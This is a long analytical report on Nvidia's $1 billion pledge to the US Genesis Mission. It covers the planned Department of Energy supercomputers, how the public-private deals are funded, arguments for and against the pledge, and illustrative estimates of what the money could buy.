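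The laboratories still used Nvidia GPUs in smaller machines. While waiting for Aurora, Argonne opened Polaris, which has 2,240 Nvidia GPUs. Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Polaris as a computer now supporting the Genesis Mission. In 2024 Los Alamos installed Venado, which combines Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia-designed processors. Venado, the largest new Nvidia system in the laboratories that year, reached 98.5 petaflops, about one-eighteenth of El Capitan's measured speed.

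### Solstice and Equinox

Nvidia began its return to the largest class of laboratory machines on October 28, 2025. At its conference in Washington, it announced seven new systems, five for Argonne and two for Los Alamos (Nvidia, 2025). The Department of Energy ordered nine machines that week, including two with AMD chips for Oak Ridge.

The biggest is Solstice, which Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are to build at Argonne with 100,000 GPUs, more than three and a half times as many as Summit had. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Solstice's power as 200 megawatts, about 24 times what Titan drew. Equinox, a companion with 10,000 GPUs, comes first and will occupy Argonne's existing computing building.

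Nvidia (2025) said that the two systems together would deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", nominally more than 1,000 times the speed of El Capitan. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautioned that the figure needed interpretation. Divided among 110,000 GPUs, it comes to 20 petaflops each, which matches the peak that Nvidia advertises for its Blackwell chips when they work with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, which is enough for many of the calculations in a trained neural network but far too coarse for simulating a reactor.

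Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, peaks at about 40 teraflops (0.04 petaflops) in the 64-bit arithmetic used for the TOP500 test. If both systems used it, their combined peak would be about 4.4 exaflops. Together they would be a few times faster than El Capitan, rather than a thousand times faster.

Solstice's design seems to have changed since then. daily.dev's *Powering the Next American Century*, which summarises an Nvidia post about the May 2026 talk, lists 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 5,000 exaflops. That is 50 petaflops per GPU, so the larger total comes from the newer chip rather than from more GPUs. Equinox was still planned to use Blackwell.

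Equinox is probably late. Nvidia promised it for the first half of 2026, while the department gave only the year. At the May talk, according to gentic.news, Equinox was "being stood up". The department had said in the previous October that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, but in late June Argonne's website still listed both systems as "in the planning stages", though the website may have been out of date. On November 20, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called Oak Ridge's Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox was not yet in service.

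Lux shows how optimistic these schedules were. In October 2025, AMD and the department planned to have it running within six months, according to *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (Reuters, 2025). By May 2026, an Oak Ridge official was giving July as the date. Lux did not appear on the TOP500 until November, when it ranked 14th, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It has about 10,000 GPUs, the same as Equinox and a tenth as many as Solstice. Solstice was announced without an opening date.

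Argonne's other three Nvidia systems have narrower uses. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Minerva and Tara as machines for inference (running a trained model to get predictions). Janus is for training people in AI and supercomputing. The partners are World Wide Technology, an equipment supplier, on Minerva and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) on Janus.

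### Los Alamos and Berkeley

HPE will also build Mission and Vision, the two Los Alamos systems, using the Vera Rubin platform, which combines the Nvidia-designed Vera CPU with the Rubin GPU. Mission will run classified simulations of nuclear weapons and replace the Crossroads supercomputer. Vision will take over from Venado in unclassified research on subjects including materials, nuclear science and energy.

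The CPU matters more at Los Alamos than it would at most AI data centres. Weapons codes often fetch data from scattered places in memory and follow different steps in different parts of a problem, so they are hard to run efficiently on GPUs. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) quotes Galen Shipman, a chief architect at the laboratory, on the need for high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data. Los Alamos was due to receive its first Vera server for testing in summer 2026.

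Neither Nvidia nor the department gave the number of GPUs in Mission or Vision in these announcements. The only available comparison comes from the Russian technology site iXBT, where *Лаборатория Лос-Аламоса начала испытания чипов от Nvidia перед запуском новых суперкомпьютеров* (Darth Sahara, 2026) says the new machines should have three times the processor performance of Crossroads. That figure excludes the GPUs, so it is a poor guide to the machines' total speed.

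In 2025 Los Alamos planned to have both machines, Mission and Vision, working in 2027. In July 2026 the department said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia had given late 2027 as the date for Mission, so Vision is probably the one delayed to 2028.

Perlmutter's successor at Berkeley is Doudna, named after Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* describes it as a Dell system on the Vera Rubin platform for molecular simulation, particle physics and AI. When the partners announced Doudna in May 2025, they expected it to produce more than ten times Perlmutter's scientific output using two to three times the power.

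| System | Laboratory | Planned size | Planned opening | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 GPUs | 2026 | Probably not yet in service |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 GPUs | No date announced | In planning in June |
| Mission | Los Alamos | No GPU count announced | Late 2027 | Processor tests due from summer |
| Vision | Los Alamos | No GPU count announced | 2027, now probably 2028 | Processor tests due from summer |
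| Doudna | Berkeley | Over ten times Perlmutter's output | 2026 | Unclear |

### Who pays for the Argonne machines, and who uses them

The department bought most of its earlier supercomputers. It set out what it needed, companies bid, and the winner delivered a machine that the laboratory ran. INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories, allocated up to 60% of the hours on the largest machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Researchers who published their results did not pay for computing time.

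Solstice and Equinox follow a different model. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes it as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". Nvidia says Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases". Companies will therefore put in money and run some of their own work. The partnership also included immediate access for the department's researchers to Nvidia GPUs in Oracle's cloud, so they would not have to wait for the new machines.

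The partners have not published the terms that would show who gains most from this arrangement. Zhang found that the October announcements left out how much the companies would pay, and laboratory spokespeople gave her no more detail. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such systems, also found it unclear who was paying for Solstice. He thinks Equinox is an Oracle "Dedicated Region", a product in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment in a customer's building. If he is right, Oracle would probably own Equinox, with Argonne as host and customer.

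More is known about Lux, which the department is building under the same general model. A department official told Reuters that the government would host the AMD machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, later told GovCIO that the laboratory leases Lux. The laboratory also operates the machine and provides the space, power, cooling and data. The department official expected many more partnerships of this type, but Argonne may have agreed to different terms.

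| | Summit | Lux | Solstice and Equinox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the hardware | Department of Energy | Companies put up the capital and Oak Ridge pays a lease | Government and industry, in unpublished shares |
| Who owns it | Department of Energy | The lessor, whose identity is unclear | Unpublished |
| Who provides power and cooling | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Unpublished |
| Who gets the time | Mostly researchers chosen by competition | The department and the companies | The department and industry, in unpublished shares |

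How the partners divide time on Solstice could matter as much as the machine's size. If the public share were half, scientists would have the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs. At 10% they would have 10,000, no more than Equinox has in total. The partners could also divide the machine by time of day or by priority. A researcher whose job has to wait for a company's would get less from the same nominal share.

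Electricity could be a large public contribution even if companies bought every chip. Running at its full 200 megawatts, Solstice would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would cost $105 million at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or more than $500 million over five years. It is not known whether Argonne will pay this bill, as Oak Ridge does for Lux.

Wright argues that the model is quick. He told an audience in May that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines, and that it now skips the long process and says, "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government." A formal competition takes years, and a GPU can be a generation old by the time the laboratory switches it on. Despite its delays, Lux arrived much sooner than a conventional purchase of its size usually would. But a competition produces public documents and rival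 bids, which help outsiders judge whether the government got a good price.

The Los Alamos machines depend on money from Congress, which is the older arrangement. The laboratory said it expected to pay for them from future funding, subject to appropriations, the annual laws in which Congress decides what agencies may spend.

### The 2025 agreement with the Department of Energy

In December 2025, about a month after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, Nvidia signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do without binding them to it. The department has made agreements with 23 other companies under the programme.

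According to Nvidia, the memorandum covers AI for manufacturing and supply chains, open-source AI, robotics, digital twins, nuclear fission, fusion, quantum computing and science in general. The two sides may also collaborate on materials, biology, underground resources and cleaning up contaminated land. They are interested in AI "co-scientists", programs that would help researchers devise algorithms and write code. Nvidia also offered to help the department connect its computers, data and laboratories into the shared platform.

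Some of this work had already started. Nvidia cited Apollo, its family of open models for weather forecasting, fluid flow and structural strength. By the May talk, there was also an open model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then fine-tuned on 100,000 fusion papers.

Nvidia's account of the memorandum lists subjects but gives no sums of money, quantities of computing or deadlines. The companies and the department settle money and machines in separate deals, such as the one for Argonne. Nvidia later reported working on Phase II awards in four fields. Two of them, quantum computing and fusion, are on the list. The other two, microelectronics and accelerator design, are not named, though the memorandum covers the use of AI to design and run experimental facilities, which would include accelerators.

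## The arguments for and against the pledge

Huang and federal officials have made most of the public case for the pledge, partly in earlier speeches and interviews about the Genesis Mission. Few people have publicly criticized the pledge itself. Most of the critics discussed here were criticizing something else, such as the Trump administration's science policy or technology companies' influence on research, so their arguments apply only partly to the pledge.

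### The case for the pledge

Supporters first argue that scientists lack equipment. In an interview with Nuwer (2026), Darío Gil, the head of the Genesis Mission, called AI and quantum computers "the new scientific instruments of our time". He argued that telescopes and microscopes let scientists see things that were too far away or too small, and that the new machines will help them understand things that are too complex. Gil led IBM's research division before joining the Department of Energy, so he has worked on both sides of the partnerships he now promotes.

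The comparison with telescopes is also an argument about access. An astronomer can't study a faint galaxy through a small telescope, and few universities can afford a large one alone, so governments and universities build a few big telescopes and share them. A biologist who can't get enough GPUs to train a model is in a similar position, while a technology company may have many thousands. Huang made this argument when he announced Solstice in 2025, speaking of "giving researchers access to the most advanced AI infrastructure", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. Kratsios said in October that the company commitments would channel billions of dollars across US science.

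Some university leaders worried about the shortage long before the pledge. In 2020 John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford University, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist there, called for a national research cloud that would give academics affordable computing and data. They feared that universities were falling behind companies in AI research and losing their best people to them. Their campaign helped bring about the National AI Research Resource, to which Nvidia later contributed. However, they were asking for a public programme, and their argument is not an endorsement of Nvidia's pledge. Statements from university presidents or laboratory directors welcoming the pledge are hard to find.

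Officials also argue that companies can deliver computing faster than the government can buy it. Wright uses this argument to justify obtaining the new laboratory supercomputers through business deals. It is at least as strong for access to existing machines, because a company with a working data centre can open an account for a research group as soon as they agree on terms.

Slow funding was a theme at a 2026 conference in Washington on AI and scientific discovery, held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group. In *America's Next Discovery Engine*, SCSP president Bajraktari reports that speakers saw a mismatch between grants that run for years and research that now moves in weeks. They cited the fast grants of the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that funders can act quickly, but said that nobody had extended those schemes nationally.

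Gil and Nvidia's Ian Buck also expect the research to speed up. According to EconoTimes, Buck described a project with Argonne that cuts some materials work from weeks to days. Gil said the digital twin of SPARC would guide experiments once the fusion machine starts. He hopes SPARC will then produce a net gain of energy within weeks or months.

The third argument for the pledge is economic. In his statement on the pledge, Huang said that scientific leadership becomes industrial leadership and creates jobs. When Nvidia and the NSF announced their earlier partnership, he similarly said that large open models for US researchers "will ignite the next industrial revolution". Crowdfund Insider also quotes Brian Stone, then performing the duties of NSF director, as saying that the investment was about innovation and "securing U.S. global leadership in science and technology".

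Neither Huang nor Stone explained the steps in much detail. The usual reasoning is that the laboratory that makes a discovery first can patent it first, new companies often start near the laboratory, and its students take their skills to local employers. Bajraktari also argues that the countries that organise fastest around a new scientific tool set the terms for everyone else. The administration is also trying to supply the trained people. AIP reports that at the October summit the Department of Energy announced a $100 million fellowship programme for four-year PhDs that combine AI with science or engineering. Jobs are the least developed part of Huang's case, since he did not say how many he expected or in which industries.

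### The case against the pledge

The most direct criticism came on the day of the announcement, when Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that "credits are not capacity." She pointed out that the companies issuing the credits sell the same machine time to customers who pay commercial rates, and that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve any of it for scientists. She noted that Bloomberg had raised the same doubt. A Phase I team has only nine months to finish its work and could spend much of that time waiting for access.

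Constantin was writing about the company pledges as a group, and her criticism fits cloud providers better than it fits Nvidia. A university that received GPUs to keep would not have to compete with paying customers for them, but her objection would apply in full if Nvidia instead gave time on its rented supercomputing service. Credits also can't pay for staff or supplies, though no prominent critic of the pledge seems to have raised this.

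Another objection is that Nvidia is creating future customers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) makes this argument about a different gift, which Nvidia released in November. That free package contains an open AI model, a chemistry dataset and instructions for adapting the model to a scientific field. Argonne and several biotechnology companies are using it to build AI agents. The site, which writes for investors, calls the dataset a loss leader, a product that a company gives away or sells cheaply to attract other business, and concludes that it sells the hardware underneath it.

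The site presents this as good news for shareholders, but a critic of the pledge could use the same reasoning. A research group that receives free computing writes its programs for Nvidia's chips and trains its students on them. When the free computing ends, the group has a reason to spend its next grant on more Nvidia computing. However, the site infers Nvidia's motive from the design of the package and cites no statement by the company. Many open models can also run on other makers' chips, so they tie a group to Nvidia less than software that runs only on Nvidia's chips would.

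Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, made a broader version of this objection in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that modern AI research depends on computing and data that a few large companies control, and that academics' dependence on these companies gives them influence over what universities study and how freely researchers criticise the companies. She also criticised a proposal for national AI research infrastructure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which she thought would strengthen the same companies in the name of wider access. Her essay predates the Genesis Mission by four years and is mainly about large technology platforms rather than chip makers.

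Free computing could also change which questions scientists ask. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn of scientific "monocultures", in which the methods and questions that suit AI crowd out the others. Scientists might then believe they were exploring every promising hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI tools can test. These tools are well suited to studying protein structure, because biologists have built huge public databases of it, but poorly suited to studying a disease with 40 known patients. Messeri and Crockett were writing about AI in science generally and did not discuss corporate gifts. Their argument applies to the pledge if a scientist who would otherwise have studied those 40 patients chooses a different project because the computing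 for it is free.

The last objection is political. When the White House presented its science agenda in July, Democrats said it masked damage to US science, according to Riddle's *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* (2026). Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* (2026) noted that the administration was at the time seeking to cut the 2027 science budget. These critics were attacking the administration's report and wider policy, more than two months before Nvidia announced the pledge.

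Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, has focused on grants the government has already cancelled. On October 1, a week before the pledge, she demanded overdue answers from Wright about research awards his department had cancelled. The committee's press release, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026), says she warned him of consequences if he kept avoiding her questions. In *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), FedScoop expects her to lead the committee in the new Congress, which would give her more power to obtain those answers. She does not appear to have criticised the pledge publicly.

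The pledge would be a distraction only if it made the cuts easier to carry out or harder to notice. A large corporate pledge might do so by giving officials good news to announce, or by letting them argue that companies can replace some public spending. Gil denied in his interview with Zhang that his office is diverting research funds, but that answers only part of this criticism.

### People who accept parts of both cases

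Several people who want more computing for science, including Gil, doubt that computing is the main obstacle. Asked at the SCSP conference what stood in the programme's way, he said that even the most prestigious US universities have not worked out how to build AI into their research. He also said that scientists need tools they do not have now. If he is right about the universities, some could receive credits and struggle to use them well. Nvidia's engineers might then be more useful to a university than the computing, at least at first.

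Bajraktari agrees that computing is important but argues that the US lead in it "will not convert into scientific advantage without data". Two company representatives gave examples at his conference. Dylan Qian of Medra said the life sciences had taken 20 years to automate about 5% of their instruments, and he blamed poor data rather than poor robots. Published papers leave out much of what experienced scientists know about making an experiment work, so a model trained on those papers does not learn it. Ron Alfa of Noetik said clinical trial results often have no permanent home and can disappear when the company behind a trial closes.

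Bajraktari is sympathetic to industry partnerships. He was executive director of the commission whose proposal Whittaker criticised, and its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later founded SCSP. Because Bajraktari broadly supports the programme, his doubts about relying on computing alone are somewhat more persuasive.

In February 2026, the Department of Energy invited more than 400 representatives of universities and charitable foundations to a meeting about the Genesis Mission. The department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records strong support for partnerships with industry. Participants thought the old route, in which public money paid for academic research and companies later turned the results into products, had become broken or inefficient. They wanted universities, companies and laboratories to work together earlier. This supports Nvidia's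 approach, but it also implies that scientific leadership does not automatically lead to industrial leadership.

The participants also said that partnerships fail when partners form them only to satisfy a funder's requirements, with no shared purpose. The department later required every Phase II team to have an industry partner, which could produce such partnerships, although nobody has shown that it did. Nvidia is involved in all the Phase II projects, so the quality of its partnerships will affect the whole group.

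Participants also questioned whether partnerships are quick, citing slow contracts, cautious university lawyers and long disputes over who owns an invention or a dataset. A company may have machines ready within days and still wait months for a university to sign. Participants asked for standard agreements that everyone could reuse. They praised a joint institute of IBM and the University of Illinois for making its work open source, which reduced the scope for disputes.

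Their favourite examples of large partnerships were the Human Genome Project and the internet. In both cases the government invested first, companies later built on that work, and anyone could use much of the result. Nvidia has not said whether scientists who accept its support must publish their data or programs openly.

Readers cannot tell who held a particular opinion or how many agreed, because the department promised participants anonymity and its staff condensed their notes with the help of AI tools. The department was summarising comments on its own programme, although the summary includes plenty of criticism.

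### The four questions in dispute

The two sides disagree less about values than about facts. Nobody cited here thinks that scientists should have less computing, and Nvidia's supporters do not defend cuts to research grants. Four questions of fact separate them:

1. How much is the $1 billion worth to the scientists who receive it? Nvidia sets the figure, while critics of compute credits doubt that researchers will get everything the figure implies. Useful evidence would include a list of what Nvidia delivers, the price a university would otherwise pay for the same things, and the share of the credits that researchers manage to use.

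2. Does the pledge add to the resources that US science would have had without it? Supporters treat it as new support, while Democrats accuse the administration of covering up the harm from its cuts. Federal budgets before and after the pledge would help to answer this, as would a record of the work Nvidia had already planned or started.

3. Does more computing speed up research in medicine, energy and materials? Huang expects breakthroughs in all three, while Bajraktari and several of his speakers see missing data and slow institutions as serious limits. The best evidence would compare similar projects with and without extra computing, and follow them as far as a tested drug, a working reactor or a usable material.

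4. Does the pledge make US science more dependent on Nvidia? Its supporters emphasise access to the company's technology, while Whittaker's argument suggests that such access can give a supplier lasting influence. Researchers could measure how much time and money a laboratory needs to move its programs to another maker's chips, and record which chips the recipients buy once Nvidia's support ends.

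## How much the billion is worth

The White House and Nvidia describe the $1 billion differently. Wilkinson reported that the White House counts it as the largest part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium. Nvidia listed three uses for the $1 billion on the same day and did not mention credits. In December, Nvidia gave another description, which EconoTimes summarised.

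| Description | What Nvidia will provide | Who will benefit |
|---|---|---|
| White House, October | AI tools and compute credits | The Genesis Mission Consortium |
| Nvidia, October | Support and investment, in forms it did not specify | Universities, US quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve government needs |
| Nvidia, December | Computing resources, staff and expertise | The Genesis Mission |

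If the White House description is exact, the whole pledge is in kind and goes to the programme's own research teams. A university physicist with no Genesis project would get nothing, and Nvidia could not count buying shares in a quantum start-up toward the pledge. Under Nvidia's October description, the physicist could receive support and the share purchase could count. Some of the $1 billion could also go to companies that give Nvidia something in return, such as shares or chip orders, so scientists could receive well under $1 billion.

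The White House probably used its description loosely. It applied the same words to $50 million from Micron, which makes memory chips and doesn't sell AI tools or computing time. Nvidia's own statements are therefore a better guide, with the October list showing who will benefit and the December description showing what they will receive. Together they suggest that "investing" in quantum computing mostly means providing engineers and computing time. However, EconoTimes was paraphrasing a company blog post, so some cash or share purchases are still possible.

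### Five forms of support

A company can meet a $1 billion commitment with cash, compute credits, donated hardware, discounts or equity investments. The cost to the company and the benefit to the recipient depend heavily on which it chooses.

A cash grant of $1 billion costs the giver $1 billion, before any tax relief, and the recipient can use it to hire a student, buy a microscope or rent a competitor's computers, within the terms of the grant. Some of the Consortium's July commitments were in cash, though the Department of Energy did not say whose. A partial split is available for one Genesis project, the $60 million nuclear project Prometheus. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) reports that companies are backing it with over $200 million in cost share and another $30 million in capital, which is money. Cost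 share is the part of a project's cost that the partners bear, and federal grant rules generally let them count goods and services towards it. Nothing indicates that Nvidia's pledge has the same proportions, but if it did, about $130 million of it would be cash.

Compute credits cost the giver much less than their face value when its machines would otherwise sit idle, because the extra expense is mostly electricity. When the machines are full, the giver loses a sale for each free hour. Unused credits cost it nothing. Unlike Amazon or Microsoft, Nvidia has rented much of the capacity behind DGX Cloud from other cloud companies. A credit from Nvidia may therefore require it to pay one of them, which would also support cloud providers.

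The terms of computing credits matter to a researcher as much as the amount. CU Research Computing's *AWS Programs for Research and Education*, a guide for University of Colorado staff and students, describes the credits that Amazon's AWS awards to individual research proposals. They expire after a set period and can be spent only on AWS services. Students can receive up to $5,000, while awards to staff have no cap. On EC2, the main AWS service for renting machines, the credits cover only "on-demand" machines, rented at the standard hourly price, and "spot" machines, which are spare capacity that AWS can take back at short notice. A researcher cannot use them to reserve machines for months at a lower rate, though long training runs often need such reservations.

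Donated hardware costs Nvidia what it spends to make the equipment, unless it could have sold the equipment to someone else. The university owns the machine, decides who uses it and keeps it after the pledge ends, but it has to provide a building, electricity, cooling and staff. In 2020, the University of Florida took on such a project with $25 million in hardware, software, training and services from Nvidia, $25 million from Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky and $20 million of its own. Software costs Nvidia even less to donate relative to its price, because one more copy costs almost nothing to make. Nvidia has charged $4,500 per GPU per year for its business AI software. At that price, it could use up $200 million of the pledge each year by donating licenses for about 44,000 GPUs.

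A recipient has to spend money to benefit from a discount. In 2025 AWS agreed to give US agencies up to $1 billion in credits by the end of 2028. According to TechRadar's *AWS is giving the US government $1billion credit*, the credits include savings on core cloud services and help with modernisation and training. The General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, presented the deal as a way to reduce federal spending on information technology (GSA, 2025). If a company offers a 20% discount and values it at $1 billion, its customers must pay $4 billion for services listed at $5 billion to receive the full discount. They save $1 billion only if they would otherwise have bought all of those services at list price.

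An equity investment gives the recipient cash in exchange for part-ownership. insideHPC's *NVIDIA GTC DC News Roundup* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Nvidia announced a $1 billion investment in the telecoms company Nokia, the same amount as the pledge. Nokia can spend the money, and Nvidia holds shares that may rise in value. An investor that pays a fair price gives nothing away. A quantum start-up might still benefit greatly from an investment, particularly if nobody else would fund it, but it would be misleading to add a share purchase to a total of free computing.

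Nvidia has supported a cloud provider in a way that fits none of the five forms. Under a $6.3 billion agreement in 2025, it promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, failed to sell (AIwire's *Nvidia Secures $6.3B CoreWeave Deal, Commits to Major UK AI Rollout* (2025)). This kind of guarantee helps the provider borrow and build, but costs Nvidia nothing if other customers buy all the capacity. Nvidia could value a similar promise to a government cloud provider at the full price of the capacity or at the much smaller amount it expected to pay.

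### What the sum could buy: an illustration

Nvidia has not published the prices behind its valuation, so the calculations below are illustrations based on assumed prices. If the commitment is spread evenly at $200 million a year and renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, each year's share would rent about 67 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to about 7,600 GPUs running nonstop all year.

| Assumed price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours per year | Equivalent GPUs running all year |
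|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 million | 11,400 |
| $3 | 67 million | 7,600 |
| $6 | 33 million | 3,800 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, the pledge would provide about three-quarters as many GPUs as Argonne plans for Equinox. Split equally among the 297 Genesis projects, that would be about 26 GPUs each, all year round. A small team could use 26 GPUs to adapt an existing open model to its own data, for example, but not to train a leading model from scratch.

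The choice of price affects the result more than anything else. Cloud companies often publish a list price and charge large customers less. If Nvidia valued each hour at a list price of $6 while universities could negotiate $3 elsewhere, the $1 billion pledge would provide computing that universities could buy for $500 million. Prices for a given chip also tend to fall as newer ones arrive, which matters over five years. Nvidia has promised a dollar value, so researchers would gain from falling prices only if Nvidia lowered the price it uses to count each hour.

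If Nvidia instead donated hardware, and each GPU cost $40,000 with its share of the server and network, it could give 5,000 GPUs a year, or 25,000 in total. If each year's batch arrived on January 1, an average of 15,000 would be running over the five years, about twice as many as Nvidia could rent for the same money at $3 an hour. Renting costs more because the price also covers the building, electricity, staff, idle time and the cloud company's profit.

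The universities would have to pay most of those costs themselves. Solstice's planned power works out to 2 kilowatts per GPU, including supporting equipment. At that rate, 25,000 GPUs would draw 50 megawatts, or about 440 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $26 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few universities have a spare 50-megawatt grid connection.

Nvidia's own cost depends on its gross margin, the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the product. If the margin is 75%, close to what the company has reported in recent years, hardware priced at $1 billion costs about $250 million to make. At 70%, it would cost $300 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the research behind the chip's design, which Nvidia pays whether or not it donates anything.

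The $250 million is a fair estimate of what the pledge costs Nvidia only if the company has hardware to spare. If customers are waiting for every GPU it can make, each donated GPU is one it could have sold at full price, and the pledge costs it close to $1 billion in lost sales. The cost would be lower again if Nvidia donated older models after demand for them had fallen. It could do that late in the five years and still reach its total by valuing them at their original prices.

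The December description also includes staff time. Assuming an engineer costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $200 million would pay for 500 engineers. Even if Nvidia spent the whole pledge on staff, each of the more than 180 Genesis projects it is involved in would get fewer than three full-time engineers. A more plausible share, say a tenth, would pay for about one engineer for every four projects. An engineer can still be worth more to a team than the same money spent on machine time, because a badly written program can waste most of a GPU's speed.

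These calculations don't account for how much the recipients value what they get. A group can spend $100,000 in cash entirely on computing if it chooses, so $100,000 in credits at market prices is normally worth no more to it than the cash, and often less. The exception is a shortage in which a university can't rent enough GPUs at any price it can afford. Guaranteed access to a reserved block of Nvidia's machines could then be worth its full stated value or more.

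### Compared with Nvidia's size and earlier giving

Spread evenly over five years, the pledge is $200 million a year. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in its 2026 financial year, which ended in January 2026, so the yearly amount is less than 0.1% of revenue, or about eight hours of sales. It is about 1.2% of the $17.1 billion that Nvidia's handout about its US operations gives for research and development spending in the same year.

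Nvidia also uses the word "commitment" broadly in the handout, which lists a $500 billion commitment to produce AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, with manufacturing partners expanding their operations. That figure is the value of the equipment that Nvidia and its partners plan to produce and sell. The $1 billion is not quite comparable, since Nvidia describes it as support for science, but the example is a reason not to assume that a commitment is a sum the company will spend.

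The pledge is large compared with Nvidia's earlier academic giving:

| Commitment | Nvidia's stated contribution | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US higher education and academic research, as stated in September 2025 | $50 million | Five years |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | $30 million | Two years |
| Open models for science, with the NSF and Ai2 | $77 million | Not included in the handout |
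| White House pledge on AI education in schools | $25 million | Not included in the handout |
| The pledge of October 2026 | $1 billion | Five years |

The new pledge is 20 times Nvidia's earlier five-year figure of $50 million for higher education and academic research. Part of it will go to quantum computing and cloud providers, so the increase for universities will be smaller. If universities received a third, they would get about $67 million a year, still more than six times the earlier $10 million a year. Nvidia may have valued the two commitments by different methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

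The NSF project is the best-documented example of how Nvidia and a public funder divide the work. The NSF is contributing $75 million of the $152 million from a programme for research infrastructure, and Nvidia is contributing the other $77 million, according to Crowdfund Insider. Ai2 leads the project, with teams from the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo. Nvidia's handout describes its $77 million as "investing" and says Ai2 will build the models on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Readers could easily mistake the whole $152 million for grant money.

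Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Foundation* reports that Huang's family foundation donated $108.3 million in CoreWeave computing for research and that Nvidia plans to give some of the recipients free engineering help. The foundation's gift is separate from the company's pledge and should not count towards it, though the engineering help could.

### What other companies have published

When Microsoft joined the July round of commitments, it said its $60 million consisted of $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years and $20 million in engineering, design and deployment support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Burt called the sum a drop in the bucket. Two-thirds of Microsoft's pledge is computing, but nobody can yet say how much of Nvidia's much larger pledge is.

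AWS has gone further and published rules. Its *Government Accelerator Initiatives* describes three credit programmes, each worth up to $50 million from 2026 to 2028. One serves the military and its suppliers, another serves the Genesis Mission, and the third serves federal science agencies and their partners. The Genesis programme is open to the national laboratories, federal science agencies, federal research institutions that work on Genesis projects, and private organisations that directly support the mission's priorities. AWS also offers training and access to its technical staff.

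To get credits, a federal agency must already have a contract that lets it use AWS, either directly or through another supplier. It then certifies to AWS that it has completed certain milestones in moving its work to the cloud or modernising it, and AWS adds the credits to its account the following month. The scheme works much like a rebate, because the agency has to commit to the service and do some of the work before it receives anything. The $50 million is a ceiling, so AWS could keep its promise and give much less if few agencies qualify.

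These steps would suit a laboratory that is already moving its data to AWS. They would be of little use to a nine-month Phase I team that needed a few hundred GPUs next week, unless its institution had an account and could pass on the credits. AWS describes these steps only for federal agencies, and other participants may have an easier route. Nvidia could avoid this problem by giving universities access without a prior contract, as hardware donors normally do.

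The AWS programmes also show how hard it is to tell a new pledge from an old one. In February 2026 AWS announced its military and Genesis programmes, worth up to $100 million together. In October the White House listed $50 million from AWS. This may be the Genesis programme, by then eight months old, or the programme for federal science agencies, which was not part of the February announcement. The science agencies' programme is called the "Golden Age of Science Accelerator", almost the same name as the October summit. The amount is the same for both programmes, so it does not show which one the White House meant.

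### Earlier promises and deliveries so far

Nvidia has not said whether its $1 billion includes earlier promises. The four earlier commitments in the table add up to $182 million, and some may overlap with each other. Even if Nvidia counted all of them again, at least $818 million would be new. The overlap is probably smaller, because the two-year contribution to the National AI Research Resource pilot should already be complete and the money for schools is not for research. Excluding both leaves an overlap of at most $127 million, or about 13% of the pledge.

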